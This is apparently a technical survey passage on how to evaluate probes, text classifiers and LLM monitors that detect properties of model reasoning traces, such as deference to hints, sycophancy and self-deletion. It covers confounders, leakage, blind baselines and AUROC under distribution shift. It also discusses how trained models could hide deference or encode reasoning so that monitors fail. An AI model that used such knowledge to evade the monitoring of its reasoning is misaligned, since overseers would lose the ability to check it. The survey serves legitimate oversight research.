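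Ivanova and colleagues removed this shortcut by making every hint correct, but the two classes still come from different questions. The labels depend on a question's switch rate, so no question has both hint-following and independent traces. In the in-distribution test set, the positives come from 64 moral dilemmas and the negatives from 55 others. A detector could do well by recognising the kind of dilemma on which Qwen is easily swayed. The problem would be worse in a test set that mixed subjects. The average switch rate was 0.58 on one set of medical questions and 0.41 on graduate-level science, but 0.02 and 0.00 on two easier sets, so medical vocabulary alone would be a useful clue.

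For the user-opinion task, Ivanova and colleagues measured a confounder, the model's indecision. They interrupted Qwen at the end of each sentence, made it continue with "So, the answer is:", and recorded the probability of each answer. The entropy of those probabilities, −Σ p ln p, is high when the model is undecided and zero when it is certain. Traces that deferred to the user had higher entropy on average, and a baseline that used only entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the out-of-distribution test, competitive with the best detectors. A detector that scores 0.83 on this task may therefore be detecting only indecision. To test whether it detects more, a researcher could compare traces with similar entropy, or check whether adding the detector to the entropy baseline improves the ranking.

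### Controls by matching

When researchers know about a confounder, they can choose the test cases so that it no longer predicts the label. In the self-deletion task, Gemma tends to issue the command late in a conversation, so a detector could succeed by counting turns. Ivanova and colleagues pair each positive with a negative that has the same number of assistant turns, and within each turn count they match the length of the last message. Some puzzles may lead to self-deletion more often than others, so the researchers let the numbers of positives and negatives from each prompt differ by at most one. Recognising the puzzle then gives a detector almost no advantage.

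Absolute length needs to be controlled for when the task is to decide whether a trace is unusually long or short for its prompt. A trace of 1,500 words may be long for an easy puzzle and short for a hard one, but across all prompts the "long" traces have more words on average. The researchers therefore pair long and short traces of similar absolute length, which reduces the average difference in length to about 2.5%.

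These controls apply only to the validation and test sets, so a detector can still learn to rely on length during training. On a matched test set, this reliance lowers its score instead of raising it. Matching therefore makes a high score more convincing, but a low score may only mean that the detector learned the wrong cue.

A researcher can check that the matching worked by testing a classifier that uses only the matched feature. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026), a paper on detecting unsupported answers, reports this check for eight combinations of model and dataset. After matching, answer length alone had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530. The check covers only the matched features.

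### Leaks and near-copies

A label leaks when the input contains information about it that the detector shouldn't have. Ivanova and colleagues warn of one form of leakage that affects probes. Suppose a detector must predict something about the hidden beginning of a trace from the rest. An LLM monitor gets only the remaining text, but a probe gets activations that the model computed after processing the whole trace, and these contain information about the hidden part.

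Leaks don't always raise a score. The model that rewrote Devbunova's requests added answers to some of them. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe misclassified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations. Afterwards it misclassified 94% to 95%. The leaked answers had partly hidden how much the probe depended on format.

Near-copies are a particular danger with reasoning traces because researchers sample each question many times, and rollouts of one question share names, numbers and phrases. In the hint task, all rollouts of a question belong to the same class, so a detector could score near 1 on a random split of the rollouts by recognising questions from the training set. Ivanova and colleagues avoid this by keeping all of a question's rollouts on the same side of the split.

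Larger groups can cause the same problem. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a word-count classifier to separate excerpts from two collections of books, and it reached an AUROC of 0.914. When no author appeared in both the training and test sets, the score fell to 0.803. Part of the original score apparently came from recognising authors or their characters.

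### Easy negatives and clear cases

AUROC is an average over negatives, so many easy ones can hide poor performance on the rest. If a detector always ranks positives above a share w of the negatives, and has an AUROC of A against the others, its overall AUROC is w + (1 − w)A. With 90% easy negatives and an AUROC of 0.6 on the hard ones, the overall AUROC is 0.96.

The termination task avoids this kind of inflation. Every cut falls just before Qwen states an answer, so the negatives also look as if they are about to end. When a trace has several possible positives, Ivanova and colleagues choose the one from which Qwen takes longest to stop on average. The probes' AUROCs above 0.90 are therefore more impressive than they would be on random cuts.

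But the same test set is easier in another way, because it keeps a cut only if at least 45 of 50 continuations agree. A cut after which Qwen has an 80% chance of stopping soon would qualify as a positive only about 5% of the time, and one with a 70% chance would qualify less than once in a thousand times. So Qwen almost always stops soon after nearly all the positive cuts, and almost always goes on after nearly all the negative ones. A detector could score the cuts in between at random without lowering its AUROC on this test.

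Mixed cases also lower the best score that any detector could reach. Imagine a detector that outputs the exact chance p that Qwen will stop soon, on a set of cuts where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the label comes from a single continuation, the positives have density 2p and the negatives 2(1 − p), so

AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2(1 − q)(1 − q²) dq = 5/6,

or about 0.83. No detector could do better, because a cut with a 30% chance sometimes ends quickly and one with a 70% chance sometimes doesn't. On clear cases the same detector would score almost exactly 1. A fall from 0.99 on selected cases to 0.83 on unselected ones could thus reflect either real weakness on mixed cases or the randomness of the labels. To distinguish these, researchers could keep the discarded cuts and compare the detector's scores with the share of continuations that stop.

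The filter for self-deletion is looser. A conversation counts as positive only if the command appears in the next reply in at least 80% of 30 resamples, and as negative only if it appears within the next two turns in at most 20%. This filter also excludes the conversations in which Gemma's behaviour is least predictable, and a monitor meant to give early warning would have to handle many of those.

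### When the label is not the outcome of interest

A detector can pass every check so far and still be of little use if the property it detects doesn't predict the outcome that matters. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found an example with probes. They generated two- to four-step arithmetic problems and put worked answers to the earlier steps in the model's context. In the corrupted versions, they made one of these answers wrong, for example by adding 1 or multiplying it by ten, and carried the wrong value through the later steps.

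Linear probes separated corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants tested, and 0.997 in the best case. The same probe scores did not predict which errors would cause a wrong final answer. On corrupted contexts alone, counting as positives those where the model answered wrongly but had answered the clean version correctly, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

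The two results are compatible because the first compares corrupted contexts with clean ones, while the second compares corrupted contexts with each other. If nearly every corrupted context scores about 0.99, the probe detects corruption almost perfectly, but its scores don't indicate whether the model will recover from the error. A developer who used this probe as an alarm for wrong answers would get an alarm for almost every corrupted context, including those where the model recovers.

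The evidence for the second result is weaker than for the first. Goel and colleagues report 258 traces for each standard model, and Qwen3-4B solved only 29% of the clean problems, so at most about 75 of its traces could be failures caused by the injected error. Even with 75, the standard error of the AUROC under chance would be 0.04, too large to exclude a weak relationship. The formula they give for the label also counts a trace as a negative if the model was wrong both with and without the error, and at Qwen3-4B's accuracy, such traces make up most of the negatives. The result therefore concerns whether the injected error changed the outcome. A probe could fail to predict this and still predict wrong answers in general.

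### Baselines that should fail

Researchers can test several of these assumptions at once with a baseline that lacks the information needed to detect the property. If the baseline scores about as well as the detector, results on that dataset cannot show that the detector found the property.

The method was useful in research on membership inference, which asks whether a given text was in a model's training data. Because developers often keep their training data secret, researchers had built test sets afterwards, taking members from sources the model had probably trained on and non-members from elsewhere. Das and colleagues tested "blind" classifiers, which did not use the model at all, on eight such datasets. The blind classifiers beat the best published attacks on all eight.

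In WikiMIA, for instance, the members are Wikipedia event pages from before 2017, and the non-members are from after the start of 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best attack identified 43.2% of the members, while a rule that looked only for the latest date in the text identified 52.3% and a word-count classifier identified 94.7%. The attacks' scores on WikiMIA are therefore no evidence that they extracted anything from the model, though these results don't prove that the attacks relied on dates.

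Attempts to repair such datasets had limited success. One group compared scientific papers from two consecutive months, but papers from the later month were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command from one conference's paper template. In LAION-MI, a set of captioned images, members and non-members were chosen so that their captions were hard to tell apart on average. Das and colleagues still used unusual characters and words to identify 8.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, while the best attack identified 2.5%.

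A year later, *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reported that most newer datasets had the same flaw. On WikiMIA-24, the best published AUROC was 0.998, and the paper's baseline reached 0.999 without using the model. On LAION-MI, however, its image-based baseline identified only 1.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, which is close to chance, and the paper judged the dataset mostly unaffected. Das and colleagues had found the difference in the captions, which an image-based baseline doesn't test, so a blind baseline's failure is evidence only about the features it was given.

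For a detector of reasoning, the closest equivalent is a classifier that gets the question but not the trace. It has no information about whether Qwen deferred on a particular run. On the self-deletion task, where each prompt has almost equal numbers of examples from both classes, a classifier that gets only the original puzzle should score about 0.5. On the hint task it might score much higher, since each question belongs to only one class.

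Length is an even simpler baseline, and often a strong one. *U-Space* (2026) reports that trace length alone predicts whether an answer is correct with an AUROC of 0.686, nearly matching a supervised method at 0.688. After controls for length, it fell to 0.524, while the paper's own method lost only 1.8 percentage points. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that the average length of several answers matched or beat some sophisticated hallucination detectors on multiple datasets.

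A TF-IDF classifier is a useful baseline for probes because it shows how well words alone predict the label. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 on sycophantic responses, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that simple word-count classifiers came close to probes at recognising malicious requests, usually with more than 95% accuracy, and inferred that both relied on surface patterns. Similar scores make that plausible but don't establish it, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. Test cases in which the words don't predict the property, like Devbunova's rewritten requests, give more direct evidence.

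When the detector is a TF-IDF classifier, researchers can read its coefficients. If the highest weights in a deference detector belong to medical terms, it has probably learned to recognize the subject of the questions rather than deference. Researchers can remove those terms and retrain it, but related words may still reveal the subject.

Token embeddings are another baseline for probes. An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a token before any further processing, so it can't reflect an inference from the context. Goel and colleagues found an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for the embedding of the last token, and took this as evidence that their probes detected the result of computation. But the last token carries little information about the rest of the prompt. When they averaged the embeddings of all the tokens, the AUROC was about 0.91, so much of the difference between corrupted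 and clean contexts was in which tokens they contained. Their best evidence that the probes detected something more general is that probes trained on any four kinds of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91.

### A comparison with stronger baselines

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) compared a probe with a wide range of baselines. They wrote families of four physics problems that differ in one irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. A computer algebra system checked that the detail couldn't change the answer. A family counted as sensitive if changing the detail reduced the log-probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer by at least 0.5, which is a fall in probability of about 39% or more. The probe had to predict from the activations, before the model answered, whether a family was sensitive.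 The comparison used 70 sensitive families and 65 stable ones.

| Predictor | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict correct answers | Activations | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | Activations | 0.760 |
| Fitted entropy classifier | Probabilities of the next token | 0.727 |
| TF-IDF classifier | Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Chain-of-thought classifier | The model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
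| Embedding probe | Embedding of the last prompt token | 0.567 |

The sensitivity probe leads the embedding baseline by 0.19 and the TF-IDF baseline by 0.11. Its lead over entropy, which requires no access to activations, is 0.033. Mishra and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of this last difference by repeatedly resampling the families and scoring both predictors on each sample. The 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe may have no advantage over entropy. They recommend comparing any probe with the simplest baseline that could plausibly explain its accuracy.

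The probe trained to predict correct answers did slightly better than the one trained on sensitivity, which suggests that difficulty explains part of the result. After the researchers adjusted the sensitivity probe's scores for predicted correctness, its AUROC was still 0.738. Near-copies may explain another part. Each test kept a whole family out of training, but 71% of the held-out families were in the same template cluster as a family in the training set. The sensitivity probe's most confident mistakes fit this explanation, since they were stable problems built on the same templates as sensitive ones.

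An earlier version of the probe reached an AUROC of 0.820 on 15 families written after training. That set contained two kinds of irrelevant detail, and the AUROC was only 0.667 and 0.688 when calculated separately for each. One kind had both higher probe scores and a larger share of sensitive families, so the type of detail confounded the overall result.

### When a surface cue is enough

A detector can reasonably use surface cues. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for TF-IDF classifiers on toxic text and on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Slurs are part of what makes a text toxic, so they are relevant evidence for a classifier. Similarly, a developer who wants to save computation by predicting when a model will stop thinking can use any word that reliably appears near the end of a trace, whether or not the classifier captures the reasoning itself.

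The cue must keep its relationship to the label wherever the detector is used, and a high score on one dataset can't establish that. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that output length predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark, but that its usefulness depended on the format of the answers. Another cue, the log-probability of the answer, reversed direction within Qwen3-8B. A high value predicted a correct answer when the model's reasoning mode was off and an error when it was on.

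Whether a cue is adequate also depends on its purpose. If a developer wants to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer, the entropy baseline from the user-opinion task may be good enough, since indecision is a reason for review whether or not the model deferred. It would be a poor choice for catching a model that firmly reached one verdict and then gave the user another, because entropy could stay low through most of the trace.

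## Which changes in the data move AUROC and which do not

AUROC depends on a dataset only through two distributions: the detector's scores on traces that have the property and its scores on traces that don't. A shift in the data moves AUROC only if it changes how the two distributions overlap.

| What changes | Effect on AUROC | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate alone | None | Deference becomes rarer but looks the same when it occurs |
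| All scores, by one strictly increasing rule | None | A new prompt format raises every score by the same amount |
| The mix of easy and hard cases | Up or down | A new topic has more questions on which the model is undecided |
| The link between a confounder and the label | Up or down, even below 0.5 | Medical terms go with deference in one dataset but not in the next |
| How traces express the property | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | After new training, the model no longer mentions the hint |
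| What the label means | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | A new model's usual answer is the old model's rare one |

Real changes often combine several rows. For example, a replacement model may defer less often, write longer traces and mention hints less.

### Base rates and rescaled scores

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that AUROC stays constant when the share of positives changes but the distribution of features within each class does not. *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance* (Webb and Ting, 2005) warns that the distribution within a class will also change if the class contains subclasses whose frequencies vary at different rates, or if some attributes influence the class. *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (Fawcett and Flach, 2005) replies that this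 objection applies mainly to one of two types of problem, and that real examples of the other type exist.

Detectors of reasoning often face the type of shift Webb and Ting described, in which the mix of cases within a class changes. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on traces that openly defer to a hint and 0.60 on traces that defer without mentioning it, against the same negatives. Its overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of trace is among the positives. If the share of deferring traces that are open about it drops from 80% to 20%, the overall AUROC drops from 0.88 to 0.67, even if the overall rate of deference stays the same.

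Attributes that influence the class are just as common. Qwen followed the professor's hint far more often on medical questions than on easier sets, so if users start asking more medical questions, deference will become more frequent and the vocabulary of both classes will change too. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a medical reporting guideline, similarly notes that hospitals that differ a lot in how often an outcome occurs may also differ in their patients.

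Applying an increasing function to every score also leaves AUROC unchanged. In *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020) simulated a medical risk model and distorted its predicted risks with different increasing functions. Some of the distorted risks were badly wrong as probabilities, but the AUROC was 0.740 every time.

A shift that changes scores can change AUROC unless the same increasing function applies to every trace. Suppose a new prompt format makes the model open each trace with the same sentence. In a TF-IDF classifier that uses raw weighted counts, the sentence adds the same amount to every trace's score before the score is converted to a probability, so the ranking stays the same. But many implementations first scale each trace's vector of counts to the same length. The added sentence then affects short traces more than long ones, and some pairs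 can swap places in the ranking.

Unlike AUROC, a measure that depends on scale can fall sharply while the ranking stays intact. Ivanova and colleagues use R² to score estimates of how undecided Qwen is partway through a trace. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The attention probe's R² was 0.42 in-distribution, but its median on four other datasets was −0.88. The researchers suspect that the probe may still detect confidence but place it on the wrong scale, since average entropy was about 0.03 on one of those datasets and 0.45 on another. A rank correlation within each dataset, which ignores scale as AUROC does, would test that explanation.

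### The mix of easy and hard cases

Medical researchers have studied this problem for years because they often develop a prediction model in one hospital and use it in another. They call the mix of patients the case mix.

The effect is easiest to see with a calibrated detector, meaning one for which a share p of the traces that score p have the property. Let m be the average score, and let D be the average absolute difference between the scores of two traces drawn at random. Then

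AUROC = 1/2 + D / (4m(1 − m)).

A detector that always outputs the exact chance that Qwen will stop soon can still have a different AUROC on different puzzles, because AUROC depends on how spread out those chances are. It is 0.83 when the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes their mean m 1/2 and the average difference D between two of them 1/3. On new puzzles where the chances are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, D falls to 1/6 and AUROC to 0.67. If half the chances are 0.05 and half are 0.95, AUROC is 0.95.

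Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived a formula for the AUROC of a single predictor that is normally distributed in each class with a common standard deviation σ. If each unit of the predictor adds β to the log-odds of the outcome, AUROC is Φ(σβ/√2). Only the product of σ and β matters, so halving the spread of the cases (σ) lowers AUROC as much as halving the strength of the predictor (β). The formula is approximate on real data. For age as a predictor of death within 30 days of a heart attack, it gave an AUROC of 0.790, while the observed value among 9,298 patients was 0.759.

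Sadatsafavi and colleagues show that different changes in the data can produce the same drop in AUROC. Their model's AUROC fell from 0.740 to 0.641 when they halved the spread of the predictor, which left the model's probabilities correct. It also fell to 0.641 when they instead halved the predictor's effect, which made the probabilities wrong. With both changes, it fell to 0.584.

The two influences can also cancel each other out. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.92 and applied it to a more varied population in which the predictor was weaker. The AUROC was still 0.92, but a model with correct coefficients would be expected to reach 0.96. A permutation test based on the change in AUROC flagged a problem in only 1% to 3% of those simulations, but in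 up to 39% of simulations where the model was still correct and the patients were merely more alike.

The same patterns appear in real data. A model that predicted death within six months of a brain injury had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Three of these studies show why the observed AUROC is hard to interpret on its own.

| Study | Observed | Expected from case mix if the model is correct | After refitting on the new patients |
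|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The AUROC fell slightly from 0.71 in both SLIN and HIT II, but for different reasons. The patients in SLIN were more alike, and the model did about as well as it could with them. Those in HIT II were more varied, which should have raised the AUROC. In APOE the AUROC was much higher than in development, and case mix explains only a small part of the rise. Most of it occurred because the same predictors separated survivors from non-survivors better in that study, although nobody had improved the model.

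More varied data do not always raise AUROC. In *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a review of heart-disease models, AUROC appeared to rise with the spread of age and total cholesterol but to fall with the spread of HDL cholesterol. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* objects to calling a model valid because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8 in one new place, since a single study covers only one population at one time.

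The direction of causation partly determines whether to expect AUROC to change. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms. If the disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, AUROC stays the same and the predicted probabilities become wrong. In prognosis, a patient's characteristics cause the outcome, so a change in those characteristics changes AUROC but leaves a calibrated model calibrated. Using 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models, van Amsterdam found that the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. Only 16 of those studies tested diagnostic models, so the comparison is tentative.

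Predicting termination or self-deletion is like prognosis, because the text so far influences what the model does next. A detector for either can stay perfectly calibrated on a new topic while its AUROC changes. Detecting deference is closer to diagnosis, because the tendency to defer influences what the model writes. But the question influences both the deference and the wording, and because of this common cause, neither AUROC nor calibration is guaranteed to stay the same on a new topic.

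If a detector's AUROC and calibration both stay the same on new data, van Amsterdam argues, the new data were probably not very different. A stable AUROC with changed calibration, or the reverse, is better evidence of robustness. Comparing the two measures is therefore useful when someone reports that a detector "generalises" to a second dataset that may just resemble the first.

### A worked example with a confounder

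Suppose a classifier is meant to detect deference to the professor's hint. The real cue is how often the trace cites the professor. The confounder is medical vocabulary, because the model deferred most often on medical questions in the training data. Within each class, the two features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Deferring traces average 1 unit higher on citations and 1.73 units higher on medical vocabulary.

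A logistic regression weights each feature in proportion to how well it separates the classes. If we rescale its score to a standard deviation of 1, the classes are 2 units apart, with 0.5 coming from the real cue and 1.5 from the confounder. The AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. The table shows this classifier's AUROC when only the link between medical vocabulary and deference changes, and the AUROC a classifier retrained on the new data would have.

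| Link in the new data | Separation of the scores | AUROC | AUROC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third stronger | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| As in training | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Absent | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Reversed, at a third of its strength | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Fully reversed | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 | 0.24 | 0.92 |

The real cue is equally strong in every row. When the link is absent, the classifier scores 0.64, less than the 0.76 that citations alone would give, because the weight on medical words now adds only noise. When the link is reversed at a third of its strength, the confounder exactly cancels the real cue and the AUROC is 0.5. A researcher could misread this as a sign that the traces contain nothing useful. When the link gets stronger, the AUROC rises to 0.96, although the classifier is no better at recognising deference.

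In-distribution tests can't expose the problem, because the confounder helps the detector as much there as it did in training. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* concentrates on out-of-distribution results for this reason.

### New models, longer traces and new labels

So far the property has looked the same in the text, but new training can change how it looks. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes three ways a trace can stop reflecting how a model reached its answer. The model may write a justification for an answer it had already chosen, encode information in words that a monitor can't interpret, or do part of the reasoning in internal computations that don't appear in the text. The paper traces the first to training that rewards correct answers whether or not they depend on the written reasoning, and suggests that the second may result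 from training that applies optimization pressure to the trace itself.

If such training removes every sign of deference from the text, the two score distributions become the same and a text classifier's AUROC goes to 0.5. Partial removal can lower AUROC further. If the model learns not to mention the professor when it defers, but still does when it disagrees, then mentioning the professor becomes a sign of independence, and a classifier that learned the old pattern will have an AUROC below 0.5.

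Longer traces can raise or lower AUROC. Suppose a classifier counts a word that also appears by chance in independent traces. If deferring traces use the word at a slightly higher rate throughout, making every trace four times as long quadruples the gap between the class averages but only doubles the random variation. A separation of 0.5 standard deviations becomes 1, and AUROC rises from 0.64 to 0.76. But if the extra uses all come from a single remark about the hint, the gap stays the same while the random variation doubles, and AUROC falls from 0.64 to 0.57.

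Switching to a new model can also change the label of an identical trace. On the shoplifting question, a trace that ends in yes counts as common because Qwen usually answers yes, but it would count as rare for a model that usually answers no. If every question reversed like this, and the two models produced the same kinds of traces for each answer, a text classifier with an AUROC of 0.7 on the first model would have an AUROC of 0.3 on the second.

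The share of hint-following labels that are really due to the hint also depends on the questions. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 80% of rollouts on questions where it would otherwise guess. The hint may be responsible for as few as 69% of those answers when there are four options, and 38% when there are two. If a detector recognised genuine deference perfectly and gave every other trace the same score, its AUROC against the labels could be as low as 0.84 on four-option questions and 0.69 on two-option questions, a difference due entirely to the labels.

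The wording of the phrase used to measure entropy can also affect AUROC. Ivanova and colleagues tried five versions of the phrase they use to interrupt Qwen and measure its entropy. On five questions, the entropies from different phrases had an average rank correlation of 0.62. They consider this broadly robust, and it may be robust enough for following the general course of a trace. But suppose someone labeled points in a trace as high or low in entropy by splitting the measurements from one phrase at the median, and a detector ranked those points perfectly by the entropy from another phrase. If the two entropies were jointly normal with that rank correlation, the detector's AUROC would be only about 0.80.

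### Changing the test set or the training set

When researchers test the same detector on a new test set, every kind of shift in this section can affect its AUROC. Ivanova and colleagues use a single test set for termination and self-deletion, so a difference in AUROC reflects only what the detector learned, apart from sampling error.

A difference in AUROC between probes trained in-distribution and out-of-distribution doesn't necessarily reflect the change of topic alone, because the training sets can also differ in size and diversity. For self-deletion, the in-distribution training set has 3,726 examples from 31 puzzles, while the out-of-distribution set has 5,696 examples from 772 prompts. The attention and SAE probes had a higher AUROC when trained on the out-of-distribution set, so out-of-distribution training isn't necessarily a disadvantage in this design. Ivanova and colleagues attribute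 the higher AUROC to the set's diversity, though its size may also have helped.

The in-distribution results on these tasks also involve a shift between training and test. Training labels for self-deletion record what Gemma did in one rollout, while test labels come from resampling. So even a detector trained and tested on puzzles is tested on a stricter definition of the property, and on easier cases, than it was trained on.

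Researchers can divide a drop in AUROC into two parts by training a second detector on the new data, as Yoo and Skapars did, and testing both detectors on the same traces. In the worked example, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.64 when the confounder's link to the label disappears. A retrained classifier would score 0.76. So 0.16 of the drop comes from losing a helpful shortcut, which no training could restore, and 0.12 comes from the old classifier's continued reliance on that shortcut. When the link fully reverses, retraining brings the AUROC back to 0.92, so the whole drop comes from the old classifier's failure to transfer.

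### Estimating the new AUROC without labels

Unlabelled traces alone can't determine AUROC. The same set of distinct scores gives an AUROC of 1 if the positives have the highest scores and 0 if they have the lowest. Every method of estimating AUROC without new labels therefore needs an assumption about how the old labelled data relate to the new data.

To check how much the new data differ from the old, Nieboer and colleagues recommend training a model to tell old cases from new ones, and comparing the spread of the detector's scores, on the log-odds scale, in the two sets. These checks can detect a change in the traces, but not a change in how the traces relate to the label.

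The simplest estimate assumes that the detector's scores are still calibrated probabilities, so the formula with D and m gives the AUROC from the scores alone. Medical statisticians call this the model-based concordance, and it supplied the expected values in the table of brain-injury studies. As van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) explain in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, it uses no observed outcomes, so it shows how the change in case mix would affect AUROC if the model were still right. The estimate doesn't reflect errors in the model. When Sadatsafavi and colleagues halved the predictor's effect, it stayed at 0.740 while the true AUROC fell to 0.641.

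A confounder makes the error in the estimated AUROC much larger. In the worked example, suppose the new data have equal numbers of each class and the same average level of medical vocabulary as before. If medical vocabulary is no longer linked to class, the estimate is about 0.87 but the true AUROC is 0.64. If the link is reversed, the estimate is about 0.88 and the true value is 0.24. The estimate stays high because the classifier's scores are still confident and the calculation assumes that confidence is accurate.

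A second group of methods assumes covariate shift, which means that the distribution of the features changes but the probability of the label given the features stays the same. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), describes a method that first weights each labelled case by an estimate of how much more or less common it would be in the new population. The method uses the weighted cases to estimate the probability that a new case with a given score is positive. It then treats that probability as a fractional label for each new case and calculates the TPR, the FPR and the area under the curve.

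This is more flexible than assuming calibration, because the meaning of a score can change even when the meaning of the full set of features doesn't. The estimate is also consistent if either the model behind the weights or the model of the outcome is correct. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) also shows that many performance measures can be estimated without assuming that the prediction model itself is correctly specified.

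The covariate shift assumption is hard to defend for reasoning traces. If the new topic uses words that never occur in the labelled traces, reweighting those traces can't represent it. In the worked example, a given number of medical words also implies a different probability of deference in the new data, whereas covariate shift requires that probability to stay the same. Collecting more unlabelled traces wouldn't help.

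The opposite assumption is that the features keep their distribution within each class and only the base rate changes. The old AUROC then applies without correction. Other methods make assumptions between these two. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) lets the mix of groups and labels change together, and *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lets the labels shift along with a few features.

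Even for a yes-or-no detector, the AUROC expected after a change in the share of positives can depend a good deal on what else is assumed to change. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% on a test set where half the traces are positive, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. In the new data, 30% of traces are positive. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) provides code for three assumptions. If the TPR and FPR stay the same, so does the AUROC. If the same proportions of flags and passes are correct as before, the AUROC falls to 0.70. If the odds of a flag and of two unobserved causes of the outcome all change by a common factor, the AUROC rises to 0.81.

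Under the first, second and third assumptions, the detector would flag 38%, 17% and 34% of the new traces, respectively. The developer can measure the actual share without labelling anything. A share near 17% would count strongly against the first and third assumptions, but a share of 36% would not distinguish between those two. Even a share that matched one of the predictions would not prove the assumption behind it.

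Labelling even part of the new data allows weaker assumptions. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) combines labelled cases with model predictions for the unlabelled ones to estimate TPR, FPR and AUROC. In its simulations of covariate shift, each case's probability of being labelled was between 20% and 80%, depending on its features, and the researchers knew these probabilities. A developer who decides which new traces to label can do the same by setting the probabilities in advance and recording them.

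## What studies found when detectors met new data

Researchers who have labelled traces from the new data can measure a detector's AUROC instead of estimating it. Few published studies do this for classifiers that read only the text of a model's reasoning. Most of the measurements come from probes, and several studies report g-mean² or the TPR at a low FPR instead of AUROC, so the size of performance drops often can't be compared across studies.

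### New topics in the testbed

Every probe trained on the mixture of non-mathematical problems had an AUROC above 0.90 on the 58 test cuts from puzzles in Ivanova and colleagues' termination task. With about 29 cases in each class, a measured AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The test therefore shows that the probes rank these cases well, but it is too small to show which probe is best. In this case, changing the training topic left the useful cues intact.

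Ivanova and colleagues describe the LLM monitors as worse than random in the same condition. This is true of the monitors' g-mean², but for a reason that has little to do with ranking. Half of the cases were positive, but both confidence monitors predicted that Qwen was about to stop in 93% of cases. A monitor that flagged 93% of cases would have a g-mean² of 0.14 even if its ranking were perfect, because it would flag 86% of the negatives along with all the positives. The monitors that returned only a verdict flagged 97% and 100% of cases.

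There was almost no distribution shift for the zero-shot confidence monitor, which learns from no examples and was given the same 58 cuts in both conditions. Only the threshold changed. Ivanova and colleagues chose it on puzzles for the in-distribution result and on 44 chemistry cases for the out-of-distribution result. The share of flagged cases rose from 76% to 93% because the threshold didn't suit the new data.

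On self-deletion, the attention and SAE probes and both confidence monitors had higher AUROCs in the out-of-distribution condition. The zero-shot monitor has no training set, so more diverse training data can't explain its gain, which probably reflects variation between runs. With only 100 test cases, chance may also account for some of the probes' gains.

The professor's-hint task has a more conventional design: detectors were trained on moral dilemmas and tested on PIQA's questions about everyday physical tasks. The zero-shot monitor's score fell from 0.77 to 0.46 and the TF-IDF classifier's from 0.65 to 0.40, while the attention probe's rose from 0.60 to 0.67. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the words that accompany hint-following on moral dilemmas don't carry over to physical common sense. If so, the link between vocabulary and label shifted.

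However, these figures are g-mean², and a random monitor can score above 0.25 on them because the task uses the adjusted TPR of Guan and colleagues, which depends only on how many hinted answers a monitor flags. Suppose the hint raises the hinted answer from 50% to 80% of rollouts, and so caused at least 37.5% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 37.5% of all traces at random gets an adjusted TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0.625, so its g-mean² is 0.625. PIQA questions have only two options, so a model that guesses will often give the hinted answer even without the hint. The TF-IDF classifier's 0.40 on PIQA may therefore be no better than chance.

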